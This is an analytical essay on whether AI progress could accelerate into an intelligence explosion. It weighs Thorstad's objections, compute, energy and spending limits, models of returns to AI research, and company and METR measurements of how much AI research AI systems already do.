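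Thorstad argues that claims of extraordinary growth require extraordinary evidence, because fast growth so often levels off. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Genewein and colleagues agree that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-curve, but add that nobody knows at what point AI progress will level off. In response to Thorstad, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They consider the weak version much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Extrapolating a ten-year trend for a few more years is hardly extraordinary, and Thorstad's point applies more to OpenAI's suggestion that the pace might last "for a long time".

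Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years, only by increasing their research effort about 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took roughly 14% more effort than the one before.

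An 18-fold increase in human researchers took four decades. Genewein and colleagues point out that if effective compute grew tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Thorstad anticipates this reply and says that the easy discoveries would still run out. He's right, but the pace of progress depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries, and in chips that difficulty grew slowly. The comparison covers only the thinking part of research, and more researchers would also need more experiments.

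His third objection is that bottlenecks slow things down. If one tenth of a process resists all improvement, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a question of how well one input can replace another. For example, if AI lacks a good researcher's taste, extra compute for AI researchers becomes less valuable while the number of humans with taste stays the same. This is a serious problem for anyone who predicts a thousandfold acceleration, but less of a problem for a steady pace, which requires no acceleration unless some input starts to run out.

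Thorstad also argues from physical constraints. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce heat that is hard to remove, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. This fits with Davidson and colleagues' estimate that current chipmaking can improve by another factor of 100, which would take about 11 years at the old rate.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in compute produced only linear gains in performance.

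However, linear gains can be large. Chess and Go use the Elo rating, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. If AI in general makes only linear gains from exponentially growing inputs, this was also true during the decade in which AI went from labelling photographs to holding conversations. This relationship counts against an explosion, but progress could continue at the old pace for as long as the inputs keep growing exponentially.

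Thorstad also addresses two well-known arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer produces proportionately more intelligent machines. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single example, from a time when easy discoveries were still available.

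Nick Bostrom modelled the growth of intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", his word for how hard the next improvement is. If an AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom instead assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The growth rate is then I divided by 1/I, or I², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, after 18 months in his example. He based the assumption on Moore's law, which he treated as the product of roughly constant effort. But the effort actually rose 18-fold, so improvements to chips were getting harder. I think Thorstad is right about this, but his argument weakens the case for an explosion without giving a reason to expect a plateau.

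### Data, chips and power

Continued progress therefore depends on exponential growth in the inputs. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of good human-written text may run out later this decade. Models can generate more text, but performance levels off or gets worse when models are repeatedly trained on their own unfiltered output.

Developers have ways around a shortage of data. They can let a model spend extra compute on a problem to find a better answer than it would normally give, then train the next model on that answer. They can also have models practise in simulated environments, which can supply as much data as developers have the compute to generate. Cunningham and colleagues mention research suggesting that most algorithmic progress already works by getting more out of the same data. Developers can probably replace much of the missing data with compute, at least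 where they can check the answers, but this increases the amount of compute they need.

More compute requires more chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Chips in larger systems also spend more time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so doubling the number of chips can produce less than twice as much useful work.

They also need electricity. If AI used 1% of the world's electricity and its consumption grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with spending, it would need nearly all of the world's electricity after five years. Utilities would have to build power stations faster than they ever have, or chipmakers would have to cut energy use per operation much faster than they cut costs. Companies have proposed putting data centres in orbit, but Genewein and colleagues warn of problems including ozone damage from rocket emissions and a higher risk of satellite collisions.

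### Running out of GDP

Capital has the simplest limit, because nobody can spend more than the world produces. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The table shows what would happen if the companies' spending grew 2.5-fold a year, the past decade's rate for AI hardware, while world output grew by 3%.

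| Year | Spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.8 trillion | 1.5% |
| 2028 | $4.5 trillion | 4% |
| 2029 | $11 trillion | 9% |
| 2030 | $28 trillion | 21% |
| 2031 | $71 trillion | 51% |
| 2032 | $177 trillion | 124% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Some of the $725 billion pays for things other than AI, and other companies and governments buy AI hardware too. But at this growth rate, an error of a factor of two in the starting figure would move the end date by only nine months. Growth would have to slow long before 2032, because the 2030 figure is not far below what the whole world now invests in everything, including homes, roads and factories.

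The four companies planned to spend 77% more in 2026 than in 2025, well short of 2.5-fold growth. Even if their spending grew by only 77% a year, it would exceed world output in the tenth year.

Investors could let AI's share of the economy rise for a while, but even an enormous shift, from 0.6% to 5% of world output, would pay for only a little over two years of growth at the old rate of 2.5-fold a year. Once the share stopped rising, spending could grow only as fast as the economy. Genewein and colleagues note that AI might pay for its own expansion by speeding up economic growth, and that economists find this feedback hard to predict. But to keep spending growing 2.5-fold a year at a constant share of output, the economy would have to grow 2.5-fold a year too. Under Christiano's test, a doubling in one year is already a fast takeoff, so relying on economic growth to sustain the old pace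 means assuming something even more extreme.

If spending stopped growing and hardware kept improving at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year instead of threefold to keep effective compute growing as fast as before. Even if world output doubled in four years, as in Christiano's slow takeoff, and spending grew with it, algorithms would have to improve more than sixfold a year.

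Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. Researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work, and some work only in large models. A slowdown in spending could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how METR's time horizon would grow under different projections for compute. A much cruder calculation assumes that the horizon doubles every four months at the old pace, and that its growth rate is proportional to that of effective compute. If spending stopped growing today but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to a little over six months. If algorithmic progress slowed as much as compute growth did, it would be about 13 months. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon after ten years would be 8 million work-years on the old trend, about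 3,000 in the milder case and four or five in the harsher one.

AI that could do four or five work-years of work in a single task would still transform a great deal of office work and research, but progress would be slower than before. To keep up the old pace for a decade, software progress would have to rise from threefold to 7.5-fold a year, which is about 1.8 times as fast on a log scale, just as growth in the compute behind it slowed. Human researchers are unlikely to manage that without a great deal of help from AI.

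## Would AI that does AI research hold the pace or raise it?

AI could supply that help by doing more of the research itself, which would start Good's feedback loop. The loop can run quickly in software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think software improvements alone might fit years of AI progress into months (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Their co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

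### From the loop to an equation

The loop starts with the number of AI researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten either way. They assume that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

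At first, each AI system may do much less work than a human expert. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that early systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people.

The next step is from research effort to better software. Economists have a standard equation for it, which in Chan and colleagues' version is:

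dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, E is research effort, dA/dt is progress per unit of time, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well parallel effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting that into the equation and dividing by A gives a software growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, its growth rate rises if the ratio λ/β is above 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and falls if it is below 1. This ratio is called r, the returns to research effort.

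In the simplest case, twice as many researchers do twice as much work in the same time, so λ is 1. Then r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, each doubling of software takes 1.59 times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next one takes 79% as long.

| r | Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
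|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59x | 79% | 4.4 months |
| 1 | 2x | 100% | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 2.69x | 135% | about 4.5 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. With r at 1.5, the equation would reach infinity in less than five months, so some factor it leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

If outside inputs stop growing, the sustained pace in OpenAI's 2023 scenario requires r to equal exactly 1 (the middle row), and there is no reason why it should. Eth and Davidson suggest that r might stay near 1 if people put up barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

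But outside inputs may keep growing, which would make a steady pace much easier to reach. Suppose r is 0.7 and the stock of compute grows at a constant rate. Under the same equation, software's growth rate on a log scale settles at r/(1−r) times that of compute, or about 2.3 times. If spending stayed flat and hardware improved 1.5-fold a year, software would improve about 2.6-fold a year. That is close to its old threefold rate, but far short of the 7.5-fold a year needed to make up for flat spending.

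Even if each doubling of software took longer than the last, AI that does AI research could cover the shortfall for a while. In Eth and Davidson's example, full automation first cuts the doubling time of software to one month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five together improve software 30-fold in under a year. The sixth doubling would be slower than the 7.5-fold pace requires, but the early gains would keep software's total improvement ahead of that pace for about three years.

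### What is known about r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Eth and Davidson rely on an analysis by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months. Epoch's median estimate of r for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of algorithms range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, but Eth and Davidson consider these less relevant to frontier AI.

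Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) used historical data from three subfields of AI and measured effort by the number of published authors. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values well below 1.

Ho and Whitfill have good reason to call for tests in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour, and the cheapest would ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

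For now, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what takes a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

That calculation uses a surprising value for λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, with no loss from researchers getting in each other's way. With the same r, a tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years if λ were 1 and almost four if it were 0.5, so two people who agree on r could still disagree by years about how fast the explosion would be.

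The estimates of r might also be too high or too low. They come from a time when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on more chips. The estimates mostly measure how efficiently developers train models, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently developers run them. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also don't account for the possibility that one brilliant AI researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. The equation has been checked mainly against industries that grow by a few percent a year.

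The studies aren't very independent either. Tom Davidson is an author of several of them, including Chan and colleagues' paper. Eth and Davidson also draw on earlier work from Epoch, where Ho and Whitfill published theirs. It seems r could well be above 1, but the data cannot rule out a fizzle.

### How big would an explosion be?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, turns these uncertainties into probabilities. It imagines that a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its stock of compute stays constant. The simulation has three main inputs:

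- the immediate speed-up in software progress, between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8
- r, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2
- the room left for software to improve, between 6 and 16 powers of ten

In the simulation, r falls as software approaches its limit. The results give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. Davidson and Houlden think that thirty years of progress in one year would require a major paradigm shift or an implausible amount of room for improvement.

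Much of the gain comes from the immediate speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from growth in compute. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and compute stops growing, overall progress starts at four times its old pace. Fitting three years of progress into one requires an average of only three times the old pace, a quarter below that starting point, so r doesn't need to be far above 1, or above it at all.

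But the estimated speed-up is partly guesswork. It is based partly on a survey of five researchers, who expected overall AI progress to become about five times as fast. When they estimated the contributions of different sources of speed-up separately, the total came to 14 times.

The probabilities therefore look more precise than they are. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability for r evenly, on a log scale, over a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts 58% of it above 1. A range from 0.3 to 3 would put only 48% there, and nobody has data good enough to choose between the two. Davidson and Houlden say that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted". They conclude more modestly that progress could easily be three times as fast for a year and might be ten times as fast.

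### Is the loop strong enough yet?

These calculations start from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to know whether the partly automated research of 2026 already feeds back strongly enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or chips. They trace the effect of a small improvement in algorithms around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms again. Each step has an elasticity, and the acceleration sustains itself if their product is above 1:

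(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is r in the earlier equation. When AI does all the research and its effort is proportional to the level of software, the other two terms multiply to 1, so the condition for acceleration reduces to r > 1. Until AI does all the research, r can be well above 1 without progress accelerating, because AI contributes too little.

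Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the compute used for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.

To estimate how capability responds to better algorithms, they use Epoch's index, the ECI. Comparing models, they find that the index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which gives an elasticity of 6.5 in the units of their equation.

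That leaves the response of research effort to capability, for which they have almost no data. So they calculate how strong the response would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, and get 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have had to become about 15% more productive when its staff switched models.

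To compare the real figure with the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear boost then. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed for a 2026 report on a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly 12-fold gain over the same 16 points.

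On these figures the three elasticities multiply to about 0.56, so the loop cannot keep accelerating on its own, but it does amplify progress from other sources. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to a further 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If the elasticities stayed constant, algorithms could keep tripling every year while outside inputs grew only 1.6-fold a year, rather than the threefold needed without the loop. A loop below the threshold can therefore help hold the pace as long as outside inputs keep growing.

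The 9% estimate is probably too high for the period it covers. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold. A twofold gain would work out to about 4% per point. Research also depends on more than labour, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast.

But an average over more than a year is a poor measure of the latest models' effect. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero to 17%, the average would have been about 9%, and the newest models would already be over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has probably been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

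The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. Other evidence would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than algorithms are improving, the return to research is lower than 1. I wouldn't put much weight on whether the current estimate is above or below the threshold, but repeating the measurement every few months with better data would be very informative.

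### Experiments, scale and stubborn tasks

Even a loop that passes the threshold could stall for lack of computing power. AI researchers need it to test their ideas, and adding researchers without adding chips leaves less for each. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments. Researchers interviewed for a separate forecast, which Forethought cites, thought they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This suggests that compute matters but good researchers can partly make up for having less.

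Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) looked for better evidence in changes in the price of labour relative to compute. If companies readily switch between labour and compute as prices change, AI labour might replace some experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues explain that the results depend on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, a software-only explosion looks impossible. Making algorithms ten times as efficient would let a company run experiments that are effectively ten times as large, but the models it wanted to learn about would also be ten times as large.

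If small experiments are informative enough, the problem is much less serious. Researchers already use scaling laws to predict the performance of large models from small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. Nobody knows how far such predictions can go.

A related problem is that the gains from some algorithms depend on the scale of training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of compute.

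Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how this could stop the loop. Suppose capability is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the amount of compute. Beyond that point, AI researchers could make algorithms a million times better without getting a more capable model, because the company would lack the chips to use them. The pace of progress would again depend on growth in compute.

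The real effect is milder than that, and it may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Compute grew rapidly for a decade, so they had good reason to develop algorithms that suited that growth. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could look for methods that work well at that scale, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Still, the effect is a good reason to treat the historical estimates of r as too high for a world in which compute has stopped growing.

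Tasks that resist automation also slow progress, as in Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. If AI can improve only some parts of training, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the loop passes the threshold for a time and then falls back below it. Some improvements also have a low limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast.

A METR experiment may show a small version of this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much less. This fits the idea that current agents find the easy improvements and then get stuck,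 though the agents' progress curve comes from a single run and newer models might go further.

Thorstad's objection applies only while the same tasks remain the bottleneck. A model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) covers research on both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues report that in this model, an explosion can happen even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. They also note that there's no data on which tasks will take longest to automate, so the model can show that an explosion is possible but not how likely it is.

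### The time around the loop

Training runs add a delay that more researchers can't easily remove. A frontier run can take three months or more, and the new model can't help design the next one until the run ends. In the meantime, developers can improve an existing model with further training or better tools, which can be much faster. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of training larger models. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation in which AI progress went partly into shorter training runs, and their broad conclusion didn't change.

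Delays matter even more for extreme predictions. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the claim that capability could grow towards a vertical asymptote, passing every finite level before some fixed date. The usual equation gives this result whenever r is above 1, but it treats improvement as continuous. In reality, a system has to produce a better successor before that successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

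Suppose the generation time can never fall below one week. Only a finite number of generations then fit in before any given date, and each one adds a finite improvement, so capability can't become infinite by that date. This holds even if each improvement is larger than the last and capability grows much faster than exponentially.

To reach a singularity, generation times have to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If generations took one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they would all fit into two years. If they took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total would grow without limit, so even that rate of shrinking is too slow. If generation times do shrink fast enough, the improvements don't need to grow from one generation to the next, as long as they add up without limit.

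Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. A program can revise the instructions around a model within seconds, but it takes months to train a new model and far longer to develop a new way of making chips. Gains from the fastest kinds of improvement would probably run out if the slower kinds stopped.

Ord suggests that something more moderate might happen instead. Progress would at first run at the exponential rate set by human researchers, and that rate would climb as AI took over and shortened the loop. When the loop could get no shorter, progress would settle into a new and much faster exponential, and finally level off near some limit. In that case AI would raise the pace first and then hold it, possibly for long enough to change the world completely. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year.

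Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion using a reproduction number, similar to the one used in epidemiology. It compares how much an improvement adds to later research with how much harder it makes further progress. If the number is 1.5, an extra gain grows 1.5-fold in each development cycle. With two cycles a year, the gain would grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, and more researchers or chips could not raise that limit unless they also shortened the cycle.

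Burtsev also shows that several companies could each be below the threshold while the industry was above it, if they learned enough from each other's advances. An estimate for Anthropic alone, like the one from Cunningham and colleagues, could therefore miss part of the loop. Fast progress doesn't prove that the loop is above the threshold, since heavy spending can also cause it. Ord adds that a measurement taken at one time can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the strength of the loop may change later.

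### Slower loops through chips and money

AI could also design better chips, and the history of Moore's law suggests that the returns would be good. The 18-fold rise in research effort, a little over four doublings, brought more than 21 doublings of transistor counts. That would make r about 5, much higher than most estimates for software. The comparison overstates hardware's advantage, because the figure for effort includes spending on equipment as well as on researchers, and AI would supply only the thinking. The main difficulty is the time it takes to build factories and fill them with new machines. AI might eventually speed that up with robots, but this feedback loop would still be much slower than the one through software.

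In another loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI more capable. The 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek combines such loops, and in it two loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Cunningham and colleagues use the same approach, adding up the contributions from software, chips and data. The total has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

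They don't have the numbers to work out how much the money loop adds, but a very rough calculation shows why it matters. They cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Over the same period, the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, and companies spent a constant share of their revenue on training compute, the money loop would add about 0.5 to the software loop's 0.56, bringing the total close to 1.

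This probably overstates the effect, since revenue also grows when customers find new uses for existing models. Investors fund much of the spending in the hope of future revenue. And the money loop can't stay this strong for long, because the size of the world economy would limit AI companies' growth. But for the next few years, the chips that money buys could affect the pace of progress as much as AI's own research does.

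### Would everything speed up, or only what is easy to check?

AI progress might accelerate without most of the economy speeding up too. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to accelerate before broad ones. A company can measure within hours whether a change makes training cheaper, while most other work is harder to check.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a narrow acceleration doesn't depend on broad capabilities. Broad capabilities also accelerate only if their gain from better algorithms doesn't shrink too fast as the algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues imagine AI solving old puzzles in mathematics and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields is slow.

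Some measures of AI progress would then be misleading. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could in theory go to infinity without AI matching people in every ability. An infinite horizon would only mean that AI could do the kinds of tasks METR tests, at any length, without failing. The systems might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

Narrow progress could also spread. While trying to improve a benchmark score, an AI doing research might discover an algorithm that learns from far less data, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. Either could help in fields where data is scarce and feedback is slow. The lag that METR found in work requiring judgment is consistent with narrow progress, but we can't tell from it whether the lag will last, because AI might find such an algorithm at any point, or never.

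## How much AI research do AI systems do today, and what do forecasters expect?

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI research AI systems already do. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which count different things.

### What the companies count

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This measure counts every line equally, whether it tidies up a chart or makes training cheaper. It shows that engineers work very differently now, but not how much more research they get done.

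In September, Anthropic published a measure closer to research, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures depend partly on Claude's judgment.

Anthropic also sets its models the fixed task of speeding up code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. Clark (2026) lists the average results in *Automating AI Research*.

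| Model | Date | Speed-up over the starting code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52x |

Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The task is useful for comparing models, but it has a clear score and leaves a lot of room for improvement. Engineers have already optimized the code behind frontier models, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely there.

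On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

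By mid-August, coding agents in OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than the humans. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. But high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents that need this much help can still meet OpenAI's definition of an intern, but they are far from being researchers.

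Nobody outside the two companies has published a check of any of these measures.

### Work that outsiders have judged

Public benchmarks test some of the same skills. In CORE-Bench, an AI system gets the code behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Clark reports that the best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In PostTrainBench, which is harder, AI agents further train small language models, and the benchmark compares the results with versions trained by professional researchers. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for the professionals.

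In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used shadow evaluations to test whether agents could produce research that an expert would accept, which neither benchmark measures. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

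Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors may have judged work that competed with their own too harshly. Still, the result fits OpenAI's data on planning and interventions. AI seems much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing or whether a result is convincing.

Productivity studies have found smaller gains than the companies' measures might suggest. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, experienced open-source programmers took about 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, software developers in METR's newer data (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026) worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without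 it.

The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own productivity. METR's later survey of 349 technical staff, the source of the 1.4-fold to 2-fold gains, has the same weakness. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it.

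Success on real tasks is a better measure. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty. Naam converted OpenAI's figures into time horizons and found much slower growth than on METR's benchmark. Both findings can be right, because success rates can rise while the length of task that agents complete reliably grows only a little.

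### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

The best evidence on the pace of research comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic. METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

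METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, Infobae reports. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was told that AI mostly assists researchers for now, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

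Earlier in the year, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. Estimates of the acceleration rose over the autumn. Anthropic put it at 1.5-fold or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 and at 1.7-fold for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9-fold estimate also includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

The conclusion depends heavily on those unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone would fit a one-time jump in capability with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady improvement at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but only people with access to Anthropic's data can test them, so outsiders have to take the decisive evidence on trust.

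METR submitted a roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

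METR's conclusion still deserves more weight than a company's announcement. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access to models and computing. Its team members disagreed about parts of the evidence and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration.

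In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were exactly right, the company could still be moving only twice as fast.

If AI makes 55% of the work needed for a new model 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long as before. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the job would still take 45% as long, a speed-up of only 2.2 times. This is Amdahl's law, the arithmetic behind Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks.

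As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more compute than in 2025, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

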